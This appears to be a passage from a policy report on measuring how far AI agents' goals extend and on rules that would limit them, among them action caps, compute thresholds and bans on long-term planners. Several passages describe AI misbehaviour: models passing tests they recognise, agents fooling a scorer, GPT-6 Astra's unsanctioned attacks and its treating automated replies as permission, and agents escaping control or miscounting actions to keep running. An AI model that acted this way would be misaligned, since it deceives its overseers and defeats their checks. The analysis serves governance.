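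The same method can also reveal a goal that is broader than its designers intended. One proposal for a safer content recommender would reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, so that it has no reason to change people's opinions. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's behaviour. By the test's standard, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

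Trained systems can also be difficult to test. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will keep making a cold room colder, so it is not an agent by this definition, though the thermostat together with its designers is. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning usually adapts to a change only if its developer retrains it, so an inspector might have to repeat the training for every change in the experiment. With a language model, describing the change in the prompt may be enough, but only if the model treats the description as true.

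Even without retraining, the number of experiments can grow quickly. The simplest version of the procedure tests each rule or variable under every possible combination of the others. With 20 rules and variables that have two settings each, that can mean more than 500,000 combinations for each one tested. More efficient procedures exist. The method also assumes that the agent always responds in the best possible way and that the experimenter can change every rule at will, and neither is realistic for an agent that works on the internet.

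### Varying the delay

An inspector could use the same idea to estimate a goal horizon by changing when a consequence arrives. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

A translation agent can spend effort on a glossary, which makes today's translation 1 point worse and one later translation 3 points better. The inspector varies the number of days until the later text arrives and records the longest delay at which the agent still works on the glossary. The inspector then raises the later gain from 3 points to 30 and repeats the test.

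| What the agent's goal covers | Longest delay accepted for 3 points | Longest delay accepted for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The current text only | Never accepts | Never accepts |
| All texts in the next 30 days, equally | 30 days | 30 days |
| All texts, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day | 10 days | 32 days |
| All texts, with a discount factor of 0.99 per day | 109 days | 338 days |
| All texts, equally | No limit | No limit |

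The second column of results is needed because testing only one size of gain would not show whether an agent has a fixed horizon or discounts future gains. An agent with a 30-day limit ignores even the larger gain on day 31, while an agent that discounts will wait longer for the larger gain than for the smaller one.

The test works only if the inspector knows what the agent believes. An agent that gives all texts equal weight, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance each day that the client will cancel, makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of 0.9. Levine describes the reverse, where a researcher who knows an agent's goal infers its beliefs from the point where its choice switches. An inspector cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and belief produce the same choices.

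The instructions can also distort the result. If the client has asked for consistent terminology over the next year, building the glossary is part of today's task. An inspector would have to leave such requests out, or compare the agent's choices with and without them. The test also covers only one kind of consequence. An agent might ignore next month's translations and still have a goal about next month's share price, so the inspector would need to test a separate series of choices for each part of the world the goal might cover.

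A questionnaire could estimate how much a model discounts future rewards. If the model had no preference between $100 today and $150 in a year, that would imply a yearly discount factor of about 0.67. But the model receives no money, and it may answer as people do in its training text or as a sensible adviser would. A translation agent that recommends saving for retirement may still have no goal beyond translating the current letter. Choices that affect the agent's own work take longer to arrange but are better evidence.

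### How strongly a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the causal test's yes-or-no verdict with a score. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. For a possible goal, the method predicts how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of success, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these predictions fits the system's actual behaviour than a random guess does.

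In a simpler version of the mouse example, without ice, a mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that moves towards visible cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts reliable avoidance as goal-directed.

One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An inspector can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant outcome. But the same evidence would appear if the agent's goal ended tomorrow, so a high score for tomorrow does not establish a short horizon. To tell the two goals apart, the inspector would have to break the link between tomorrow's state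 and next week's, as in the third step of the mouse experiment.

The method can also find the wrong goal. In a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues let the agent succeed by reaching any of up to four squares. The agent headed for the nearest ones, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour very well. Something similar could happen with goal scope. If a company's agent pursues long-term profit mainly by treating today's customers well, a goal limited to today's customers may predict its behaviour almost perfectly.

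The calculation requires a finished system and an inspector who can try out different behaviours in its environment. It may be intractable in environments much larger than a grid. A low score may mean only that the inspector measured the wrong variables. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, similarly find that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings. They propose a simpler check of whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many goals that reward only a few situations, but they too tested it in toy environments.

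Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something that is easier to test in a language model, which is whether it uses its abilities fully on the goal in its prompt. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

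To estimate the full-ability score, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had up to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them, but its measurements of the blocks had random errors of about 10 percent. The researchers first recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated which blocks a model with that accuracy would choose.

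They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

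The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model and not just the task. If so, a regulator might learn something general from a fairly cheap test. However, all the tasks involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues also could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the environment's replies.

The score's main limitation as a measure of goal scope is that it covers only the goal in the prompt. A translator that puts all its ability into the current letter scores 1 whether or not it also has a goal about next year's letters. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because it could come from a competing goal or from training that favoured short answers.

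*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that might seem to offer a more direct test of short-sightedness. If an agent can reliably achieve goals with several steps, a researcher can estimate from its choices alone how likely an action is to have a given outcome. The estimate improves with the number of steps. For an action that succeeds half the time, and an agent that does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. If an agent is only good at goals about the very next step, a researcher can learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices.

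But the agents in these theorems receive their goals from outside, and the results concern which goals they can achieve. This measures ability, as METR's time horizons do. A system that can achieve a 200-step goal when asked may have no such goal of its own.

Another kind of test looks for goal drift, which is an agent's departure from its assigned goal over a long interaction. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, cite a 2025 evaluation of this kind by Rauno Arike and colleagues. Drift tests need a finished agent and long runs, and they measure reliability more than scope. An agent that drifts from a narrow task may just be distracted rather than pursuing a broader goal, and an agent that never drifts can still have an open-ended goal, such as keeping a server running. A drift test can help an inspector decide how far to trust the written instruction as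 a description of the agent's goal, but the inspector still has to read the scope from that instruction.

### Measuring agency inside a model

Tests of behaviour are vulnerable to a system that behaves well only for the test. Boddy and Joseph therefore propose measuring agency from a model's internal activity. They divide it into three dimensions:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks;
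- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking people for clarification;
- goal persistence, or how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its methods when they fail.

Their method starts with examples of a model showing more or less of each property on multi-step tasks. Researchers would then train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the property from the numbers passing between the model's layers. A second probe would supply a direction in which to shift those numbers. With *h* for the numbers at one layer, *v* for the direction and α for the size of the shift, the model would continue with *h* + α*v* instead of *h*. Software would adjust α until the first probe gave the desired reading. The user would set the desired levels with three "agency sliders".

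The design builds on an earlier dashboard that let people see and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments of their own, so it is unknown whether probes can find the three properties or whether moving a slider would change an agent's behavior over a long task.

The proposal comes with four regulatory tools. Regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to check that a system stays within its designated level of agency under hostile conditions. They could set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for systems with high agency in sensitive work. Governments could set an absolute ceiling on agency, comparable to an emission standard, to prevent society-wide harm.

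None of the three dimensions measures goal scope. An agent can pursue even a narrow goal persistently. A system with a goal for the next century might ask for permission at every step and give up easily when refused, in which case it would score low on both independence and persistence. This matters for the settings Boddy and Joseph suggest. They would give agents in critical infrastructure low rigidity and little independence, but high persistence for the sake of reliability. Yet OpenAI says in its account of the Hugging Face incident that persistence can amplify misalignment.

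A probe for goal horizon would be more relevant. Researchers could train it on examples where a model knowingly gives up a result now for one next month, and on otherwise identical examples where it does not. They could run it on any finished model whose internal activations they can access, and perhaps on models still in training. But the probe might learn to respond to any mention of distant dates, in which case a model that forecasts bond prices would seem to have a long horizon. It might also miss a long-term goal that the model represents differently from those in the examples.

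### When a model recognises the test

As AISI warned about GPT-6 Astra, a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a test. This would distort any measurement based on behaviour. Suppose an agent would sacrifice its current task for a long-term gain in 40 percent of real opportunities. If it recognises nine tests in ten and never makes the sacrifice in those, the inspector sees it in only 4 percent of tests. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 40 percent.

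A system with a long-term goal has the strongest reason to behave this way, because its developer could retrain it or switch it off if it fails the test. A system whose goal ends with the current task usually has less to gain, but it may still try to fool the inspector if its task is to pass the test, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to fool a scorer. Recognizing a test can also produce the opposite error, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might act like a scheming machine and appear to have a broader goal than it has.

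A failed test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one, provided that the model treated the situation as real. Inspectors could make tests harder to recognise by building them from ordinary work, such as a real translation job with an optional glossary. They could also tell the model in half of the runs that it is being evaluated, and compare the results with the other half. A large difference would show that the model's behaviour depends on whether it expects an inspection. If there were no difference, the model might still have recognised the test in both halves.

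Testing very capable agents could itself be dangerous, because the test has to give them a real or convincing chance to misbehave. Cohen et al. (2024) argue that there is no safe way to test some of these agents.

### A language model as examiner

Nearly all of these tests require a finished system, and by then the developer may have spent most of the money. McCluskey's objection to the causal test therefore applies equally to the scores, the drift tests and the probes. Deciding at the start of training would be cheaper, but the decision would have to rely on the developer's plans and code.

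McCluskey suggested letting a strong language model decide. The developer would show all the relevant code to a specially configured version of GPT-5, which did not yet exist, or to a similarly powerful model. The developer would then ask it an exact set of questions to find out how much weight the new system would give to events weeks or years in the future. McCluskey also wanted to measure breadth but was very unsure how to ask about it.

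He expected the procedure to approve clearly safe systems faster than a human authority would, and to make it harder for established companies to use the rules against newcomers. He also thought a government that relied on an AI examiner would have to admit openly how powerful AI had become, which might make politicians take the risks more seriously. But he thought the examiner might often give inconclusive answers, or be easy to fool into approving dangerous software. He estimated a 25 percent chance that AI would become good enough for a valuable version of this before it was too late to benefit from a slowdown.

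Models have advanced well beyond GPT-5 since then, so the examiner's limited ability to read code is probably less of an obstacle than in 2023. The examiner could check the episode length, the discount factor and any procedure that selects among versions of the system. It could also read plans for memory files, timers and standing instructions, which might show that a product such as the inbox assistant will have a broad goal even though each run is short.

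But a goal that the model acquires in training isn't in the code. Before training, even someone who understood the code perfectly could only estimate which goals training is likely to produce, and researchers cannot yet do so reliably.

Developers could also exploit a fixed set of questions by rewording their plans until one version passed. If the examiner wrongly approved a dangerous design 5 percent of the time, and each result were independent, a developer who tried 20 versions would have a 64 percent chance of at least one approval. A regulator could reduce this problem by recording every submission and keeping some questions secret, though secret questions would make it harder for honest developers to know in advance whether they complied.

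After training, the examiner could also review records of what the system did. Language models can already judge quite well whether an agent exceeded its permissions, which the records usually show. But the records often don't show why an agent stayed within them. The examiner might also be closely related to the system it examines, as in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

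## Where proposed rules draw the line

Nobody can yet inspect a new AI system and determine how far its goals extend. Most proposed rules therefore restrict something easier to check, such as how a developer trains a system, how much computing power the training takes, or how many steps the system may take without human involvement. A good rule would cover dangerous systems and leave harmless ones alone. Inspectors would be able to apply it before training, and developers would not be able to avoid it by dividing a long project into many short tasks. Each of the main proposals fails at least one of these requirements.

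### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues came closest to proposing a legal limit on goal scope. They called on governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that an advanced reinforcement learning agent that maximises reward has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if they might withhold that reward, and they extend this argument to long-term planning agents in general.

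Jakub Kraus read out the definition when he interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen's central example was a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon. He conceded that some such agents would be harmless and even "magnificent", but he argued for banning the whole type because nobody yet understands how to build the harmless ones or tell them from the rest.

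The ban would apply only to agents that are also capable enough to escape human control. The definition Kraus read out sets no threshold for "long". When he asked for the best boundary available now, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimating what resources and training would produce them. In practice, capability would mostly determine which agents were banned. This approach avoids setting a number of days, which faster agents would soon make too generous, but the developer of a very capable agent with a three-month goal could not tell from the definition whether the agent was legal.

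The definition depends on what someone designed the algorithm to do, so an inspector could apply much of it before training by reading the planned episode length, discount factor and tasks. For the same reason, it would not cover a long-term goal that a model acquired by accident in training.

Cohen argued that if a developer tries to prove a sufficiently capable agent safe by testing it, the test will be either dangerous or uninformative. An agent given a real opportunity to escape control might take it. If the opportunity is fake and the agent realises this, it can work out that it must pass the test to be deployed, and behave well until then. Cohen warned that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that fake opportunities expose the most advanced agents of the day, all of them useless for the first agent that recognised the opportunity as fake.

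Tests of weaker agents still have some value despite this argument. AISI's simulations revealed unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, even though the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. The argument helps explain why the proposal singles out long-term goals, since an agent whose goal ends with the test gains nothing from being deployed afterwards.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because he expects that even very good imitators would not act in radically superhuman ways. But in a 2025 paper, he, Bengio and their colleagues point out that developers train models to imitate almost everyone who has written anything, not one person. With tools, fast search and millions of cooperating copies, such a model could exceed human abilities. The exemption may also cover fewer leading systems now than in 2024, when Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners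 but "not very strong ones". OpenAI has since trained models specifically to persist at difficult tasks.

He accepted that the ban would sometimes stop harmless agents, and wanted governments to relax it as research showed more clearly which agents would escape given the chance. But he was not optimistic about finding a very tight boundary, and thought it too risky to wait for one.

Chaining short tasks is a harder problem for the definition. If a court read "algorithm" to mean only the model, a developer could connect a short-sighted model to memory and a timer and avoid the ban. If the court read it to mean the whole system, the ban could cover the combination, but a customer who added the memory and timer would have built the banned agent, possibly without knowing it.

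### Training compute as the threshold

Cohen used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training, as a rough substitute for measuring capability. A regulator could exempt all systems below a certain amount of compute if it was confident that none of them could escape control. Cohen did not know what that amount was. He mentioned powers of ten with exponents from the twenties to the thirties, so his guesses differed by a factor of billions.

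A developer can estimate training compute in advance. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* applies this to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The result is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector could do this calculation from the developer's plans and later compare it with records of the computers used. No measure of goals is nearly as convenient.

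A training-compute threshold does not measure a system's goals. It would cover a very large translator whose goal is limited to the current text, but exclude a small trading agent with a permanent goal of enriching its owner. The threshold would also need regular revision, because more efficient training methods could produce the same abilities with less compute.

Chaining avoids a limit on training compute completely, because the scaffold that starts the inbox assistant every ten minutes adds nothing to the compute used to train the model. *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, by IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami, makes a related objection that much of an advanced agent's ability comes from computation after training, such as searching through many possible plans before acting.

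A limit on that later computation would have its own problems. Inspectors would have to decide where one run ends if an agent saves its results for another run. Several people might run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, which would raise the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut. An agent could also use a long search to find a good sequence of steps, then train its model to produce the whole sequence at once, so that it could do the same work the next time with very little computation.

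### A cap on autonomous actions

Osogami therefore proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row without human supervision. His rule allows sequences of up to *T* actions once enough evidence shows that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. If agents had worked safely with a limit of 50 actions, for example, the regulator could raise it to 51. After reaching the limit, an agent could consult a human and continue under careful supervision.

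The rule doesn't require anyone to identify the agent's goal. An agent with a secret plan for the next century and one whose only goal is to finish a report would both have to stop after *T* actions. The rule also avoids the main difficulty with impact penalties, since an agent can record its own actions much more easily than the state of the world. Osogami argues that more actions allow an agent to achieve more, so the set of dangerous sequences grows with length, though he doesn't claim that every long sequence is more dangerous than every short one.

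But nobody can test all the sequences the rule refers to, because even an agent that chooses among 20 actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions. Regulators would have to rely on a sample, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without causing harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three harmful runs in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for lost emails, but not for human extinction, which is the harm Osogami writes about.

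The limit also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting those with a tangible effect on the world, such as a call to another program or a message to a person, and ignoring the individual tokens of a model's reasoning. A developer could then try to put a lot of work into one action, for instance by having the agent write and run a program that sends 10,000 emails. Osogami replies that every available action must be safe on its own under normal conditions, and that an agent with actions too open-ended to check is not ready for use. Applied strictly, this would rule out many harmless programming agents, since running new code is most of what they do.

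Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and how actions count towards it, and evidence that action sequences shorter than the limit are safe. An inspector could review the first two before training, but the evidence has to come from a trained agent. The rule therefore controls how a finished agent is used but doesn't help anyone decide whether to train it.

Osogami addresses chaining by extending the count to groups of agents. If one agent passes its results to others, the regulator would treat all their actions as a connected graph and limit its total size. A central controller could keep the count, or the agents could report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that work together by chance. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not intended the 1,200 agents on the message board to communicate at all. With a limit of 100 actions each,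 they could still have taken 120,000 actions in total.

Something must also enforce the stop. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its objective includes doing so. It would be safer for a separate program to keep the count, since an agent whose goal favored continuing would have an incentive to miscount. The rule would also have to define supervision. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. Similar replies could restart the count indefinitely if the rule accepted them as supervision.

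### Removing goals, or keeping abilities narrow

Bengio now proposes building AI systems without goals, so no one would have to measure how broad their goals are. His Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces possible explanations of the evidence, and an inference machine uses them to calculate how likely a given answer is. If a doctor asked whether a drug would shrink a tumour, the system would return a probability, such as 30 percent.

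Bengio and colleagues argue that this removes goal-directedness because every question has one correct probability, given the world model. A perfectly trained system could not choose a different answer to influence the person asking. As a further precaution, the system could answer as though it did not exist or could not affect the rest of the world. An election forecast, for example, would then not account for its own effect on voters.

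A legislator could base an exemption on this design, allowing any system whose training rewards only accurate probabilities. An inspector could read that objective in the code before training. But a real network only approximates the correct answer, and its errors leave some room for unintended behaviour. The underlying methods have so far worked only with short theories about specific subjects, and no one knows whether they would work in a system as large as today's leading models.

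A user could easily abuse the exemption by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having ordinary software carry out each answer. Bengio and his co-authors recommend using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say the law would also have to deal with such misuse.

The same kind of system could monitor agents that other companies build. It would estimate how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and block those that were too risky. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence equally well, but only one implies that the action would be disastrous. An ordinary network might use only the harmless explanation, whereas the monitor should average the two and report a 50 percent risk. A law could require such a monitor for agents with broad goals instead of banning them. But the monitor would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked,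 and nobody has yet built one that meets the full design.

According to the paper, narrow agents that have goals, such as those that drive cars or operate drug-discovery equipment, might be safe enough if their abilities are too limited for them to escape control. "Narrow" here refers to what a system knows and can do, not to its goal. A developer could train such an agent on data for a single task, or use a general model to train a smaller, specialised one, and then restrict its actions to the same field.

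A rule that permits only narrow agents would allow many useful products that a ban on goals would forbid. An inspector could examine the planned training data, but would have to test the finished system for evidence that it lacks other abilities. The rule would miss dangers that arise when narrow agents cooperate, a possibility the paper raises. It would also restrict an agent built on a general model, even if the agent's only goal was to translate one letter.

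### Commercial pressure toward long-running agents

All these rules would restrict something companies want to sell. In the abstract of his talk on Scientist AI, Bengio says the commercial value of automating human tasks is one reason agents' abilities are growing rapidly. A predictor can identify which customers are likely to leave a business, but an agent can also write to them, offer a discount and update the accounts. An agent that can do this for months without supervision saves the business more of its employees' time.

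A low limit on autonomous actions would be unpopular because of the interruptions. An agent that must stop for approval after every 20 actions would stop nine times before finishing a 200-action task. If a person needed ten minutes for each review, the task would take an hour and a half of human attention, perhaps as long as doing it by hand. The company would have a strong reason to ask for a higher limit, count fewer things as actions, or encourage its customers to approve everything without reading it.

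Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. Bengio and his co-authors cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than all investment in it so far. The figure is speculative, but even a much smaller prize would encourage companies to take risks they might avoid if their competitors did too. They add that economic and military competition selects for more autonomous systems, and they consider global coordination the only solution.

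A law can remove some of this pressure because, unlike a voluntary limit, it binds every company in a country, but it doesn't bind companies elsewhere. Cohen suggested treaties with other governments, or export controls on the necessary hardware where diplomacy seemed unlikely to work. In the meantime, he thought requiring large companies to disclose more about their safety tests could help.

### The wording of current rules

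The law in force does not draw a line at broad goals. In the European Union, the term "AI agent" has no legal definition, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Agents are not a separate category and instead fall under the Act's general definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model. The definition of an AI system mentions varying levels of autonomy and explicit or implicit objectives, but those words determine what counts as AI and don't distinguish systems with short-term objectives from those with long-term ones.

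Autonomy matters more in the rules for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and so classifies it as a model with "systemic risk". According to the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive in this classification. The Act does not ban these models but places additional duties on their providers, who must assess and manage risks, including those from the models' autonomous capabilities and use in agents.

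The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working-group chairs included Bengio, offers providers a way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A small company that built a long-running agent on someone else's model would probably not be one of them.

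The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Agents that count as high-risk systems will face further requirements, starting in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines in May to help companies decide which systems are high-risk. The Commission describes its thinking about how to regulate agents as preliminary.

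Singapore has official guidance specifically for agents. Mayer Brown's update on Singapore (2026) describes agentic AI as able to plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, a description that would fit both a program that books one flight and an agent that runs a company for years. The framework, launched in January 2026, recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, introduce technical controls and help users act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government presents it as guidance for deploying agents, so it does not forbid any type of goal.

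California's legislature based its line on harm in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill addressed harms such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. Kraus noted that these seemed to include serious crimes an AI system committed autonomously. Cohen thought the bill was not really about losing control of AI. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on advanced models, which they identify mainly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

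### Three systems under each rule

These rules would have very different effects on the system that forecasts a bond's price in ten years, the one that maximises this quarter's profit and the inbox assistant. The table assumes that the forecaster's only goal is to give the best estimate from today's evidence. It also assumes that the inbox assistant has standing instructions, a notes file and a timer, and that bringing in more clients is one of its goals.

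| Rule | Ten-year forecaster | Quarterly profit maximiser | Inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planning agents | Allowed | Unclear, unless the law says whether three months is long | Banned if capable enough and the law covers the whole system |
| Limit on training compute | Depends on the size of the model | Depends on the size of the model | Depends on the size of the model |
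| Cap on autonomous actions | Allowed, since it only delivers one estimate | Must stop for a human at the cap | Allowed, unless the law adds its runs together |
| Exemption only for systems without goals | Exempt if trained only to give accurate probabilities | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The ban on long-term planning agents sensibly doesn't cover the forecaster, because the forecaster doesn't choose plans by their effect on the bond price. A developer could turn it into a long-term planning agent by giving it money to trade and rewarding it for being right in ten years. The question about the bond would be the same, so an inspector would have to look at the reward and the available actions.

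No definition of "long" handles the profit maximiser well. A limit of one year would allow it, and a limit of one month would restrict it but would also restrict an agent that spends six weeks moving a hospital's records to a new system. A short limit can also make a system more careless about later harm. The profit maximiser gains by cancelling all maintenance if the machines will last until the end of the quarter. A profit maximiser with a ten-year goal would have to count the cost of replacing them.

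Restarting the profit maximiser every quarter for ten years would not automatically give it a ten-year goal, since no version would give up profit now to benefit the next. But the owner could still select for long-term investment, as population-based training can, by keeping the versions that left the business in the best condition.

The inbox assistant shows the weakness of a cap on actions most clearly. It could take five actions in each of its 52,560 annual runs, or 262,800 a year, without exceeding a limit of five. Osogami's graph could connect the runs through the notes file, but then an assistant that only filed newsletters would also reach the limit. To treat the two differently, a regulator would need to consider what the actions are for and how much they can affect.

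### Grades instead of a single line

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes grading agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can do).

The autonomy scale adapts one that engineers use for self-driving vehicles. At level 1, a system can do a single automated task. At level 3, it does most tasks itself but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. On the efficacy scale, the same power to act gets a higher grade in the physical world than in a simulation. For example, an agent with limited powers gets a 1 in a simulation, a 2 if it can affect the world only through people, and a 3 if it can act physically.

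They graded four systems, all from 2024 or earlier.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Different grades would call for different precautions. A system with little autonomy might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need constant monitoring and a way for people to take over. High efficacy would call for stricter safety measures, and high generality would call for rules that apply across several industries. When goals are too complex for a person to check the results directly, developers might need other AI systems to help evaluate them, or methods for examining the model's internal reasoning.

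Graded rules reduce the damage from uncertain measurements. Suppose inspectors can estimate a system's autonomy only to within one level. If the law banned everything from level 4 upwards, a small error could get a legal product banned, and companies would fiercely dispute the result. If each level added a moderate duty instead, the same error might mean an extra audit. Developers would also have less reason to design systems that fell just below a boundary.

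The method also handles chaining fairly well, because it grades a system in a particular use, not just the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools and memory can change an agent's grades even if the underlying model stays the same, and they recommend regular reassessment for each use. Under this scheme, the inbox assistant would need a new assessment when its developer added the notes file, and another for the timer and tools. A customer could still make those changes privately without being noticed.

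Goal complexity differs from goal scope, however. It covers how many steps and subgoals an agent can manage, whether the agent must balance competing aims and, at the highest level, whether it can generate its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the length of the tasks an agent can complete as a possible measure, which would also be evidence of ability. A Waymo car gets a 4 for goal complexity because it must balance safety, speed and comfort, but its goal can end with the current trip. An agent told to keep one server running indefinitely might get a 1 or 2. A scale for law would need to grade goal horizon and breadth separately.

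Adding the grades would also produce odd results, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't suggest it. The Waymo car would come first with 14 points, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 13, although a general model with access to computers seems more relevant to fears of losing control than a car that can only drive. A regulator would need to decide which combinations of grades matter. High autonomy may be acceptable in a contained simulation, for example, but not in a power grid.

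Cohen's argument about testing still applies to a graded scale. If an agent could escape human control and would behave well in every test, audits and monitoring might not be enough, even if they increased with its grade. Legislators could add a ban at the top of the scale, like the absolute ceiling on agency that Boddy and Joseph propose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited.

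Such a prohibition would again require a decision before training, when a developer knows the planned compute, tasks and rewards but may not know which tools customers will connect to the model or how long they will let it run. An inspector could grade the model only provisionally, and would have to decide whether to grade the product the developer describes or the most autonomous system someone could build from the model.
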